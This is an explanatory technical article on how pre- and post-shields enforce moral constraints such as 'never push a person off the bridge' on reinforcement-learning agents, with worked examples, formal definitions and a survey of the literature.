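# How post-shielding enforces moral constraints on reinforcement-learning agents

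## Reinforcement learning, moral constraints and the bridge example

A shield is a component that stops a reinforcement-learning agent from carrying out forbidden actions, both during and after training. It can sit before the agent and give it a list of permitted actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and replace any forbidden choice with a permitted one. The second arrangement is called post-shielding. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) described both arrangements.

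Shielding comes from engineering, where a forbidden action might be flying a drone into a building. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make artificial agents behave ethically, have since applied it to moral prohibitions. In one of their test cases, a robot must deliver a package across a narrow bridge without pushing anyone into the water. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues introduced this setting in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), and Dargasz built a working simulation of it in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

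### How the robot learns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward. The robot observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state, where it repeats the process. One run from start to finish is an episode. Over many episodes, the robot learns which actions lead to more reward, without being given a route.

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that transition. Most versions add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

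When nobody else is around, the state is the robot's position on a grid, the actions are moves up, down, left and right, and every move succeeds. The robot receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the delivery point and 0 for everything else. The discount factor γ makes earlier deliveries worth more. A reward at step n is multiplied by γⁿ⁻¹, so with γ = 0.99 a delivery at step 10 is worth 0.91 and a delivery at step 20 is worth 0.83. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards in an episode, and training aims to maximize the expected return.

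The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. To find a good policy, many algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward, discounted as above, from taking action a in state s and following its policy from then on. If the robot stands on the tile directly above the delivery point, the correct Q-value of "down" under the best policy is 1. The correct Q-value of "up" is 0.98, because the robot would have to come back and would arrive two steps later. Once the Q-values are correct, the best policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

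The robot usually does not know the transition probabilities, so it has to build these estimates from experience. The algorithm known as Q-learning corrects an estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the robot has just received, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. If α = 0.5 and all Q-values start at 0, the Q-value of stepping onto the delivery point rises to 0.5 the first time the robot does so and to 0.75 the second time. Only after this step has gained value do the Q-values of moves onto the tile before it begin to rise, and the value then spreads backwards through the grid. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the Q-values instead, as in Dargasz's simulations.

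A robot that always took the action with the highest current Q-value would settle on the first route that worked and never discover a shorter one. It therefore has to explore by sometimes trying other actions. A common method, called ε-greedy, is to take a random action with probability ε and the one with the highest Q-value otherwise. The value of ε starts high and falls during training.

### The bridge with people on it

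The full environment has a northern and a southern shore, separated by water and connected by a narrow bridge. The robot starts in the north and must deliver its package in the south. Some people cross the bridge, and others walk along the shore, where they may reach a dangerous spot and fall in. If the robot moves onto a bridge tile where someone is standing, it may push them into the water. People in the water can't get out alone, and they drown after a while unless the robot helps them. The robot now has six actions: the four moves, "pull out", which rescues a person from an adjacent water tile, and "idle", which leaves the robot where it is.

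Dargasz made nearly all of this adjustable, including the number of bridges, the chance that a collision pushes a person into the water and how long a person stays afloat. The basic version is a seven-by-seven grid with one bridge and two people. One crosses the bridge, while the other walks along the southern shore and falls in at a fixed spot. A collision always pushes the person off the bridge, and drowning takes 15 steps.

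In this larger setting, the MDP's state must include the robot's position and also where each person is and, for those in the water, how long they have left. If the state were only the robot's position, a robot in front of an empty bridge and a robot in front of an occupied one would be in the same state and would have to act alike.

What the robot should do is clear if there is only a person on the bridge or only a person in the water. It is much less clear when someone is drowning on the far side and someone else is blocking the bridge, which Baum and colleagues present as a moral dilemma. These differences do not affect a robot rewarded only for delivery, which goes through the person on the bridge if that is quickest.

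### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

The obvious remedy, adding moral considerations to the reward, changes what the robot learns but does not guarantee that it will never push anyone into the water. Dargasz gives a plausible version of such a reward: −1 when the robot pushes a person into the water, +1 when it has rescued everyone, and +1 for the delivery, as before.

The Q-value of stepping onto an occupied tile starts at an arbitrary number, so the robot learns about the penalty only after it has knocked someone off a bridge and received the −1. Exploration still causes pushes even after the estimates are right. With ε = 0.1 and six actions, a robot standing above an occupied bridge tile moves down at random about once in every sixty decisions. This is harmless in a simulator but would hurt people if the robot kept learning after deployment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*,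 an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, reports a demonstration in which a simulated delivery drone had to avoid buildings and a hostile drone, and was penalised for every violation. Without a shield, the drone eventually learned to avoid collisions but accumulated violations while learning, whereas the same learner with a shield had none.

A robot that knows the penalty exactly may still push, because the penalty is only one term in a sum. Say that a person stands motionless on the only bridge, that the robot is right in front of them, and that it can reach the delivery point in five steps if it goes straight through. The push comes at step 1 and costs 1. The delivery comes at step 5 and pays G. With γ = 0.99 the return from pushing is

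−1 + 0.99⁴ × G ≈ −1 + 0.96 G

and the return from waiting forever is 0. For G = 1 pushing comes to −0.04, so the robot waits. If the package is urgent and its delivery pays 10, pushing comes to +8.6 and the robot pushes. The designer can raise the penalty to 10, which brings the sum down to −0.4, and the robot waits again until someone hands it a package worth 20. Uncertainty tilts the sum in the same direction. Suppose that a collision sends the person into the water only half the time and that the robot gets past either way. The expected penalty is then 0.5, and with the original reward of 1 for delivery the return from pushing is +0.46. The robot now pushes for an ordinary package.

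A designer can compute a penalty large enough to enforce a moral constraint, but it is only reliable in the environment for which it was computed. Dargasz used a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that finds the smallest weight on the moral rewards that makes the best policy also the morally best one. In the basic bridge environment, the resulting agent pushed nobody in 1,000 test episodes. Dargasz then trained another such agent in a version with two bridges, where a person permanently blocked the left one, and afterwards moved that person to the right one. The agent pushed people off 195 times in 1,000 episodes and made only 477 deliveries. Getting back to zero pushes required a new weight (2.49 instead of 1.95) and a new round of training. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people, computing the weight exceeded the two-hour limit. A penalty can therefore be enough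 where the designer knows the environment completely and the environment does not change, but most places where one would want a delivery robot do not meet these conditions.

### Costs with a bound

The problem with the sum above is that it counts pushing and delivering in the same total. A constrained MDP counts them separately. It keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP and adds a list of pairs (cᵢ, bᵢ). Each cᵢ is a cost function, which assigns a number to every combination of state and action, and each bound bᵢ is the most cost of that kind the agent may accumulate. The task is to find the policy with the highest return among those that keep every cost within its bound.

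For the bridge, the prohibition on pushing becomes

c(s, a) = 1 if taking action a in state s pushes a person into the water, and 0 otherwise; b = 0.

A single push raises the accumulated cost to 1, which exceeds the bound of 0, so the policy is ruled out. The reward for the delivery, whether 1 or 10,000, doesn't affect this comparison. The bound of 0 matters as much as keeping cost separate from reward, because with a bound of 1 the robot could push one person and still satisfy the constraint. Some formulations limit the expected cost instead of the cost in each run. With a bound of 0 the two are equivalent, because costs that are never negative can average 0 only if pushes have probability 0.

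This determines which policies are acceptable, but it does not restrict a robot that is still learning, so the robot may incur costs before it finds an acceptable policy.

Dargasz also assigns a cost of 1 to every person who drowns. If both bounds are 0, a robot in the dilemma may have no permitted action. Setting the bound for drowning at 1 gives priority to not pushing. But Dargasz doubts, with good reason, that rescue should be a constraint at all.

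### Constraints and goals

Not pushing people off the bridge is a moral constraint, an obligation that the robot meets by never doing something. Rescuing a drowning person is a moral goal, which the robot achieves by bringing about an outcome. A robot that always stayed idle would meet the constraint but rescue no one.

The constraint and the duty to rescue also leave the robot with different amounts of freedom. When the robot stands directly above a person on the bridge, the constraint rules out "down" but leaves the other five actions open, so the robot can pick whichever best serves the delivery. Dargasz treats the duty to rescue as a duty to rescue as fast as possible, which makes it an optimisation problem with its own policy. That policy selects exactly one action in each state, so the delivery has to wait.

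Computer scientists draw a related distinction between properties of a system's behaviour. A safety property states that something bad never happens. More exactly, any endless run that violates the property has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, "the robot never pushes anyone" is a safety property because if the robot pushes someone at step 12, the first twelve steps are enough to establish the violation. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Any finite opening stretch, however bad it looks, can be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

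The difference between constraints and goals does not always match the difference between safety and liveness. In the most natural version of the rescue, the goal "nobody drowns" is a safety property, like the constraint against pushing, because a drowning happens at a definite step and is final. Adding a deadline to a goal generally makes it a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* counts even "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes" as one. Not pushing differs from preventing drowning in the robot's part in the harm. If the robot were removed from the environment, it would push nobody, but people would still fall in and drown. Dargasz connects this difference with the old philosophical view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which philosophers still dispute.

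The obligation to rescue is a liveness property only if it has no deadline. Suppose that people who fall into the water cannot climb out but never drown. The robot should still pull them out eventually. If it ignores someone for a thousand steps, most people would say it has behaved badly, but it has not yet violated the obligation, because it could still rescue them at step 1,001. The same is true after a million steps. No finite stretch of behaviour can violate this obligation, so no bound on accumulated cost captures it.

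A duty to rescue is awkward for a shield to enforce, because a shield works by blocking forbidden actions and there is no particular action to block. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a partial solution: keep the agent out of any state where success has become impossible. A drone, for instance, must not drain its battery before it arrives. This keeps the rescue possible, but the robot could still put it off forever. A shield that forced the rescue would have to intervene at a particular moment, and whichever moment that was, the robot might have been about to go on its own.

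## Placing the shield before or after the policy

A pre-shield sits before the agent and a post-shield after it. Both can use the same permitted set, meaning the actions the shield allows in the current state.

### One time step under each placement

Suppose the robot stands on the northern shore, directly above a bridge tile with a person on it. Moving down would push the person into the water.

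With a pre-shield, both the shield and the agent receive the current state. The shield computes the set of permitted actions, here every action except "down", and sends it to the agent. The agent picks one of these actions, say "idle", and its choice goes straight to the environment without being checked, because "down" was not among the options. The environment executes the action and returns a reward and the next state.

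With a post-shield, the agent receives the state but not the set of permitted actions. It chooses from all six actions and proposes "down". The shield also observes the state and, because "down" is forbidden there, sends "idle" to the environment instead. If the agent had proposed "left", the shield would have forwarded it unchanged. The environment executes the action it receives and returns the reward and the next state. In the protocol of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the agent also receives the executed action, so it can attribute the reward to "idle" rather than "down". The agent may submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single proposal.

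Some rules require the shield to store information about earlier steps. In one example from the same paper, a water tank's valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after it opens or closes, so the shield must track when the valve last moved. A pre-shield then needs an extra message in each step reporting which action the agent chose, because it outputs the set of permitted actions before the agent chooses. The rule against pushing doesn't require stored information, since the state already contains everyone's position.

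### Formal definitions

Let S be the set of states and A the set of actions. The two shields are functions of different types:

σ_pre : S → 2^A

σ_post : S × A → A

Here 2^A is the set of all subsets of A. The robot's six actions have 64 subsets, and in each state the pre-shield outputs one of them. The post-shield takes the proposed action as a second input and outputs a single action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define it by cases, which in a slightly simplified form are

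σ_post(s, a) = a if a is in σ_pre(s), and f(s, a) otherwise.

The designer supplies the function f, which selects the replacement. It can return the same harmless action every time, such as braking, or the permitted action with the lowest risk. It can also return the permitted action with the highest Q-value, which stays closest to what the agent has learned.

A policy π and a post-shield together form a new policy, the post-shielded policy. If π picks exactly one action in each state, the definition is

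π_post(s) = σ_post(s, π(s)).

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, gives a more general version, in which the agent and the shield may use the whole history and the agent may choose at random. The shield itself involves no chance. The probability of executing an action is therefore the total probability of all the proposals that the shield turns into it:

π_post(a | s) = Σ π(a′ | s), summed over all a′ with σ_post(s, a′) = a.

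Suppose the robot above the occupied tile proposes "down" with probability 0.6, "left" with 0.2, and "up" and "idle" with 0.1 each. If the shield replaces "down" with "idle", the post-shielded policy idles with probability 0.7, moves left with 0.2 and moves up with 0.1. A pre-shield would usually remove "down" and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, so the robot would move left with probability 0.5 and idle or move up with 0.25 each. Both placements prevent the robot from pushing anyone, but with the same policy and permitted set, it mostly waits under post-shielding and mostly moves away under pre-shielding.

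### From traffic lights to learning agents

Shields were first designed for hardware that engineers could not verify. A chip design may be too complex for engineers to prove that it always meets its safety requirements, or it may include a bought-in component whose source code is unavailable. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) proposed attaching a small component to the design's output to enforce a few critical properties, whatever the design does.

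One example is a controller for the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield immediately changes at least one of them to red. It can't halt the system or wait to see what happens next. The same is true of the robot's shield, because the robot must take some action at every time step, even if that action is "idle".

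Bloem and colleagues required a shield to satisfy correctness and minimum interference. Correctness means that the design and the shield together always satisfy the properties. Minimum interference means that the shield changes the output only if necessary, and then as little as possible. Each requirement is easy to meet without the other. A shield that turned every action into "idle" would prevent the robot from pushing anyone into the water but also from delivering packages, while one that forwarded every action would never interfere, even when the robot pushed people into the water.

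The hardware shield is a post-shield in today's terms because it corrects the output of a finished design. Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer then worked with Mohammed Alshiekh and others to bring shields into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a 2017 preprint that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. The paper kept the post-shield and added a pre-shield, which is possible because a learning agent, unlike a finished circuit, can choose from a list of allowed actions. The idea of one controller restricting another is older than either paper. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* places shielding within supervisory control theory, a framework from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables some actions of lower-level ones.

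The 2017 paper computes both shields the same way until the last step. The pre-shield outputs every action after which the agent can still stay safe. The post-shield outputs the agent's proposed action if it is one of these, and otherwise an "arbitrary but fixed" safe replacement. This basic version intervenes only when it must, but it doesn't require the replacement to resemble the agent's proposal, so it keeps only half of the original idea of minimum interference.

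Cano Córdoba makes the same gap precise by defining a minimal shield as a correct shield that interferes with an agent only when every other correct shield would too. If a minimal pre-shield exists, it is the only one. Minimal post-shields must override the same proposals, but they may replace them with different actions. A complete list of moral constraints therefore determines what a minimal pre-shield does, while the designer of a post-shield still has to decide what the robot should do instead of pushing. Cano Córdoba also points out that the definition counts all interventions equally. Replacing "down" with "idle" is no worse by this measure than sending the robot back the way it came.

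### What a pre-shield requires of the agent

A pre-shield works only with an agent that can use the set of permitted actions. Cano Córdoba calls an agent "pre-shield-ready" if it takes this set as an extra input and gives every action outside it probability 0. An agent that uses Q-values can meet this condition by comparing only the Q-values of permitted actions. It also has to draw its random actions from the permitted set when it explores, or the robot would still push people by accident.

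Other algorithms train a neural network to output the probabilities of actions directly. Here the usual technique is action masking, which Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe in detail. The network first gives each action a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σ exp(lⱼ)

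where lᵢ is the score of action aᵢ and the sum runs over all actions. The mask replaces the score of each excluded action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, whose exponential is practically 0. If the robot's six actions all have the same score, each has probability 1/6 before masking. With "down" masked, its probability drops to 0 and the other five rise to 1/5.

Masking comes from game-playing programs, where it excludes moves that the rules don't allow. The video game Dota 2, for instance, has a combined list of 1,837,080 actions, most of which are unavailable at any given moment. The technique works unchanged for moral constraints, because the calculation doesn't depend on why an action is excluded.

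The learning algorithm also has to take the mask into account. Huang and Ontañón tested this in a small strategy game in which the agent harvests resources. When they used the mask to select actions but ignored it when updating the network, agents on the largest map needed 49% of the training steps to solve the task. Agents that used the mask for both needed 18%. Adding a pre-shield may therefore mean changing the algorithm's code, unless a masked version already exists.

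Stable-Baselines3, a Python library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, includes a masked version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm of this kind. It takes a list with one entry per action, "true" if the agent may take the action and "false" if not. According to the library's documentation page, *Maskable PPO*, it does not support policies with their own memory or continuous actions. If the robot set its speed and heading as continuous numbers, it would have no list of separate actions to mask. For such cases, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a projection, which replaces a forbidden action with a nearby permitted one. This is in effect a post-shield, because the policy must propose an action before the projection can be applied.

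Masked PPO applies the mask automatically during training, but afterwards the programmer has to pass it along with every request for an action. Leaving it out raises no error, since the mask is then optional. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask and then ran them without one. On the largest map, their average return was 17, compared with 40 for agents that kept the mask, and they tried to command a non-existent unit about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. These agents had never had to learn which actions to avoid. A delivery robot that had always relied on its mask might likewise walk into people without it.

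### Attaching a post-shield to a finished policy

A post-shield needs only the state and the agent's proposed action, so an engineer can add it to a trained policy without retraining the policy or knowing how it works. In their university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan cover only pre-shields because these are simpler to explain, but they note that post-shields can be easier to combine with some deep-learning algorithms.

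The agent and the shield can receive different information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* includes an experiment with the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which the agent steers a submarine. The agent received only images of the screen, while the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen supply and number of divers on board from the simulator. The shield overrode the agent when the submarine had to surface for oxygen, or when it was about to surface too early with no divers on board. The agent never broke either rule while the shield was in place. A camera-driven delivery robot could work the same way, with its shield getting people's positions from separate sensors on the bridge.

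However, a finished policy doesn't adjust to being overruled. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a post-shield to a trained policy at deployment and warns that shields that intervene only at the last moment can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region. On the bridge, this could happen if the shield always replaced a push with "up". The robot would retreat one tile, return to the bridge once "down" was permitted again, and repeat this for as long as the person stood there. Replacing the push with "idle" would stop the oscillation, but the robot would still be stuck if the person never moved.

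### Shields as software wrappers

Current software implements both placements as wrappers, which are layers of code around the simulated environment that the agent's actions and the environment's responses pass through. Pranger and Könighofer provide two such wrappers in TempestPy, a Python library for computing shields and using them with standard reinforcement-learning programs. They also released MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds for testing the shields, with hazards such as slippery tiles and hostile agents.

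TempestPy calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training starts. At each time step, its PreShieldWrapper component looks up the current state and gives the agent a mask of the permitted actions. PostShieldWrapper lets the agent choose any action and, if necessary, replaces it before it reaches the environment. PostShieldWrapper works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm, although the replacements can bias what the agent learns.

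Both wrappers have to map what the agent observes to a state in the shield's model, which contains only the features that matter for safety. For the rule against pushing, the model would keep the positions of the robot and the people but could omit the value of the package. The user generally has to write this mapping function, but MiniGridSafe generates the model from the environment, so the two match from the start.

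The wrappers also differ when every available action is too risky. PreShieldWrapper then offers the agent the least risky actions, even though they exceed the limit. PostShieldWrapper relies on the user's function f to choose the replacement. Pranger and Könighofer define f as a function that should select a safe action, but no safe action exists in such a state. Anyone who uses PostShieldWrapper for a robot that may face moral dilemmas therefore has to decide in advance what f returns when no action is safe.

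The published demonstrations provide little evidence of how well PostShieldWrapper performs. Pranger and Könighofer used PreShieldWrapper with masked PPO in both of their demonstrations, one with slippery tiles next to lava and one with a patrolling adversary. The drone demonstrations in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also used pre-shields.

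## How the shield filters a preference list

When the agent proposes a single action and a post-shield rejects it, the function f supplies the replacement, and the designer may have had to write f without knowing the agent's second choice. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Mohammed Alshiekh and his co-authors suggested a way to make post-shielding less restrictive for the learning algorithm. The agent sends the shield a ranking of several actions, called a preference list here, and the shield executes the highest-ranked action that it permits.

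### The filtering procedure

If the agent has n actions, each time step runs as follows:

1. The agent ranks k of its n actions, where k is at least 1 and at most n, and sends the list (a₁, …, aₖ) to the shield, most wanted first.
2. The shield tests a₁. If a₁ is permitted, the shield sends it to the environment and stops.
3. Otherwise the shield tests a₂, then a₃ and so on, and sends the first permitted action it finds.
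4. If nothing on the list is permitted, the shield picks a fallback action, which is a permitted action outside the list.

Written as a function of the state s and the list L, this is

σ_list(s, L) = aᵢ for the smallest i with aᵢ in σ_pre(s), and f(s, L) if there is no such i.

With k = 1, this is the ordinary post-shield. The procedure needs only a yes or no for each action, so it works with either a model of the environment or a learned risk estimator.

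### One step at the bridge

The robot stands on the northern shore, directly above a bridge tile with a person on it. A second, empty bridge is two tiles to the left. The delivery point is on the southern shore, four tiles to the left of the robot, so the robot can reach it in nine steps over either bridge. The only reward is 1 for the delivery, and γ is 0.99.

"Down" and "left" both begin a nine-step route, so both have a Q-value of 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923. "Idle" wastes one step and has a Q-value of 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914. The person doesn't affect these numbers, because pushing doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

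The robot breaks the tie in favour of "down" and sends the list (down, left, idle). The shield tests "down" and rejects it because the move would push the person into the water. It then tests "left", finds it permitted and sends it to the environment without testing "idle". From the next tile, the shortest route leads over the empty bridge, so the robot takes it and delivers the package at step 9, the same step at which it would have arrived if it had pushed the person. Dargasz works through a similar step in which the shield excludes only "down" and the robot moves left because "left" has the highest Q-value of the five remaining actions.

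If the robot sends only its first choice and the fallback is "idle", the shield rejects "down" and executes "idle". If the person hasn't moved, the robot is still in the same state and proposes "down" again. A person who stays for 20 steps delays the delivery to step 29, when it is worth 0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.755 instead of 0.923, and a person who never leaves prevents it. The robot has equal Q-values for "left" and "down", but a list with one entry can't include both.

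### When filtering and pre-shielding agree

If the robot ranks all its actions by Q-value, the post-shield has the same effect as a pre-shield with the same permitted set would have on a greedy agent. A greedy agent always takes the available action with the highest Q-value.

To see why, order the complete list so that Q(s, a₁) ≥ Q(s, a₂) ≥ … ≥ Q(s, aₙ), and let aᵢ be the action the post-shield executes. Every action before aᵢ is forbidden, since the shield would otherwise have stopped earlier. Every action after aᵢ has a Q-value no higher than that of aᵢ. No permitted action therefore has a higher Q-value than aᵢ, which means that

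aᵢ = argmax Q(s, a), taken over all a in σ_pre(s).

A greedy pre-shielded agent also chooses by this rule. The argument requires at least one permitted action and three further conditions.

The Q-values must be fixed and the same in both cases. Two robots that are still learning, one behind each kind of shield, may end up with different Q-values.

Both agents must also break ties the same way. In the example, "pull out" has no effect when nobody is in the water, so it wastes a step like "idle" and has the same Q-value of 0.914. If the shield forbade both "down" and "left", one robot might choose "idle" while the other chose "pull out". This difference is harmless, but a tie between two routes could send the robots over different bridges.

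The last condition is that neither agent explores. Suppose an ε-greedy robot has ε = 0.1 and six actions, of which only "down" is forbidden. With a pre-shield, the robot draws its random actions from the five permitted ones, so exploration gives each a probability of 0.1/5 = 0.02. With a post-shield, it might draw the first entry of its list from all six actions and order the rest by Q-value. Each permitted action is then drawn first with a probability of only 0.1/6 ≈ 0.017, and whenever the robot draws "down", the shield executes the best permitted action instead. The four other permitted actions have a combined probability of 0.08 with the pre-shield and 0.067 with the post-shield, so the post-shielded robot explores less. If the robot shuffles the whole list whenever it explores, the difference disappears, because the first permitted action in a random order is equally likely to be any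 of the five.

The placement of the shield thus makes no difference to the behaviour of a trained robot that no longer explores, as long as the robot sends a complete list. Dargasz implemented a post-shield with a preference list but likewise saw no intrinsic advantage in either placement for this kind of agent.

The two placements also share a weakness, because both rely on the robot's Q-values. Suppose the delivery point were straight below the robot, five steps away over the occupied bridge. A robot trained without a shield would give "down" a Q-value of 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, "idle" 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951 and "left" 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941. The value of "idle" is that high because it is calculated as if the robot could go down in the next step. With "down" forbidden, "idle" has the highest remaining value, so the robot will wait forever if the person never moves. The detour over the empty bridge would take nine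 steps and be worth 0.923. Neither a complete list nor a pre-shield helps, because the ranking itself is wrong. Training with the shield in place can correct it.

### Policies that choose at random

Many trained policies sample an action from a probability distribution instead of always taking the best one. For these policies, the equivalence holds only if the agent builds its list in a particular way. When the agent proposes only one action, as in the earlier example, the robot mostly waits under a post-shield but mostly moves away under a pre-shield. To see how a list changes this, suppose the robot above the occupied tile chooses "down" with probability 0.6, "left" with 0.3 and "idle" with 0.1, and that "down" is forbidden.

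Masking "down" leaves 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and rescaling this to 1 gives

left: 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75  
idle: 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

Replacing "down" with "idle" gives

left: 0.3  
idle: 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7

A preference list can restore the first pair of numbers if the agent draws it without replacement. The agent draws the first entry with the original probabilities, removes that action, rescales the others and draws again. The robot then executes "left" in two cases: if it draws "left" first, or if it draws "down" first and "left" second. After "down" has gone, "left" has probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and "idle" has 0.25. This gives

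left: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75  
idle: 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25

The result holds for any number of actions and any permitted set, provided that the list is long enough to include a permitted action. Before the agent draws its first permitted action, it has removed only forbidden ones from the draw, so the permitted actions keep their original proportions. The first permitted action on the list therefore has the same distribution as under masking.

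Sorting the list doesn't have this effect. If the robot draws only the first entry and sorts the others by probability, "left" always comes directly after "down", and the robot moves left with probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. If it sorts the entire list, it sends (down, left, idle) every time and always moves left. An engineer who adds a list-filtering shield to such a policy therefore has to decide how the policy produces its list, because the probabilities don't determine the order.

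### How long the list should be

The list never needs to include all n actions. If the shield rejects n − 1 actions and at least one action is permitted, the remaining action must be permitted, so the robot needs to list only five of its six actions. The list can often be much shorter. If the shield forbids at most m actions in any state, a list of m + 1 actions always contains a permitted one.

For the rule against pushing, m is usually 1. Dargasz built this assumption into the shield, which uses a neural network to pick the one action most likely to push someone. If the shield rejects the robot's first choice, the second is therefore always available. The assumption fails when the robot is on the bridge with one person in front of it and another behind it, which did not happen in Dargasz's experiments. The rule then forbids both "down" and "up", so a robot that sends only these two actions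 gets the fallback.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* compares list lengths in an experiment on a 15-by-9 grid, where a robot had to visit two coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or another agent that circled the centre. The robot had four moves, so a list of three was as good as a complete one. It found the optimal path only when it sent three actions and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected. With a list of one, or with penalties, it settled on a worse path. This supports longer lists, but it can't show that better replacements were the reason, because a longer list also gave the robot more updates per step by letting it learn from several entries at once.

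Filtering a list can take less time than computing the whole permitted set. A pre-shield has to judge every action before the agent chooses, while a list-filtering shield stops at the first permitted one. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, a pre-shield for the robot needs 300 milliseconds per step to check all six actions. The filter needs 50 milliseconds on most steps and 100 when somebody blocks the robot's first choice. The time saved could matter for the normative supervisor that Dargasz describes, a post-shield by Emery Neufeld that uses a theorem prover to check whether an action complies with a set of rules. Filtering saves no time if the shield looks up its answers in a finished table, or if one pass through a neural network scores all the actions together.

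In the worst case, only the last entry is permitted and the shield has to check the whole list, so a robot with a deadline must allow time for this. A short list limits the number of checks, provided that the fallback doesn't need checking too. Under the rule against pushing, "idle" needs no check, because a robot that stays where it is pushes nobody.

### Choosing the fallback action

A fixed fallback action must be permitted in every state where the shield might use it. "Idle" qualifies under the rule against pushing, but "up" does not, because somebody may be standing behind the robot. A designer who wants the robot to retreat needs a fallback that depends on the state.

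Beyond this, the theory allows minimal post-shields to differ in their replacements. Cano Córdoba proved that when the agent must stay safe whatever the environment does, any deterministic strategy that keeps it safe can supply them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* adds that while an agent is still learning, the rule for choosing the replacement must not change over time. The rule may involve chance and may depend on the state and the list. But if the designer switched the replacement from "idle" to "up" halfway through training, the same list in the same state would lead to a different result, and the usual proofs that learning converges would no longer apply.

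Cano Córdoba also studied two ways to choose among safe fallbacks. One maximises robustness, the smallest number of steps from the resulting state to an unsafe one. The other maximises controllability, the longest observation delay under which the agent could still stay safe. The two measures can differ by any amount. In a grid-world experiment, fallbacks of either kind tended to stabilise the agent, and the shield intervened less often.

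At the bridge, "idle" leaves the robot one step away from pushing the person, while "up" puts it two steps away, so a shield that maximises robustness would prefer "up". If there is only one bridge and the person on it never moves, a robot that always proposes "down" triggers the shield at every step with "idle" as the fallback. With "up", it oscillates as described earlier and triggers the shield only every second step. This halves the interventions but brings the package no closer to its destination, so fewer interventions are weak evidence that a fallback is good for the task.

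Sometimes the shield permits no action, so the agent has no permitted action to fall back on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using a predefined emergency action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. Another option is to define the permitted set so that it is never empty. Suppose people move unpredictably on the bridge, and even the robot's best action has only a 0.5 probability of avoiding a collision. A shield that requires a probability of at least 0.6 permits nothing. A shield that requires at least 0.6 times the best achievable probability, which Cano Córdoba calls a relative threshold, permits any action with a probability of at least 0.3. It always permits the safest action, but it also permits considerably more dangerous ones. A shield can avoid this by using an absolute threshold and permitting only the safest action when nothing meets it,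 but then the agent has no choice in those states unless several actions are equally safe.

### Continuous actions

A robot that sets its speed and direction as continuous numbers can't rank all its actions, but the shield can still project a single proposal onto the permitted set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods with formal guarantees, distinguishes this from action replacement, in which the substitute need not be close to the proposal. In symbols, projection is

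σ_proj(s, a) = argmin ‖a′ − a‖, taken over all a′ in σ_pre(s),

where ‖a′ − a‖ is the distance between the two actions.

Suppose an action consists of an eastward and a southward speed in metres per second, and the robot proposes (0.3, 1.0) with a person just ahead of it. The shield permits any action whose southward speed is at most 0.2. The nearest such action is (0.3, 0.2), at a distance of 0.8. Standing still, (0, 0), is also permitted but is about 1.04 away. Projection therefore slows the robot down but keeps its eastward movement, whereas a full stop would remove both components.

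Here the shield chooses an action by distance instead of by the ranking, and distance is a less reliable guide to the agent's preferences. On a wide bridge with a person in the middle, the permitted headings might be those at least 30 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead. If the robot proposes 5 degrees left, the shield chooses 30 degrees left, which is 25 degrees away, over 30 degrees right, which is 35 degrees away. If the left side leads to a dead end, the robot may have a much higher Q-value for the right, but the shield doesn't use Q-values when it projects. A designer could instead have the robot sample ten headings, rank them by Q-value and send them as an ordinary preference list, with projection used only if the shield rejects all ten.

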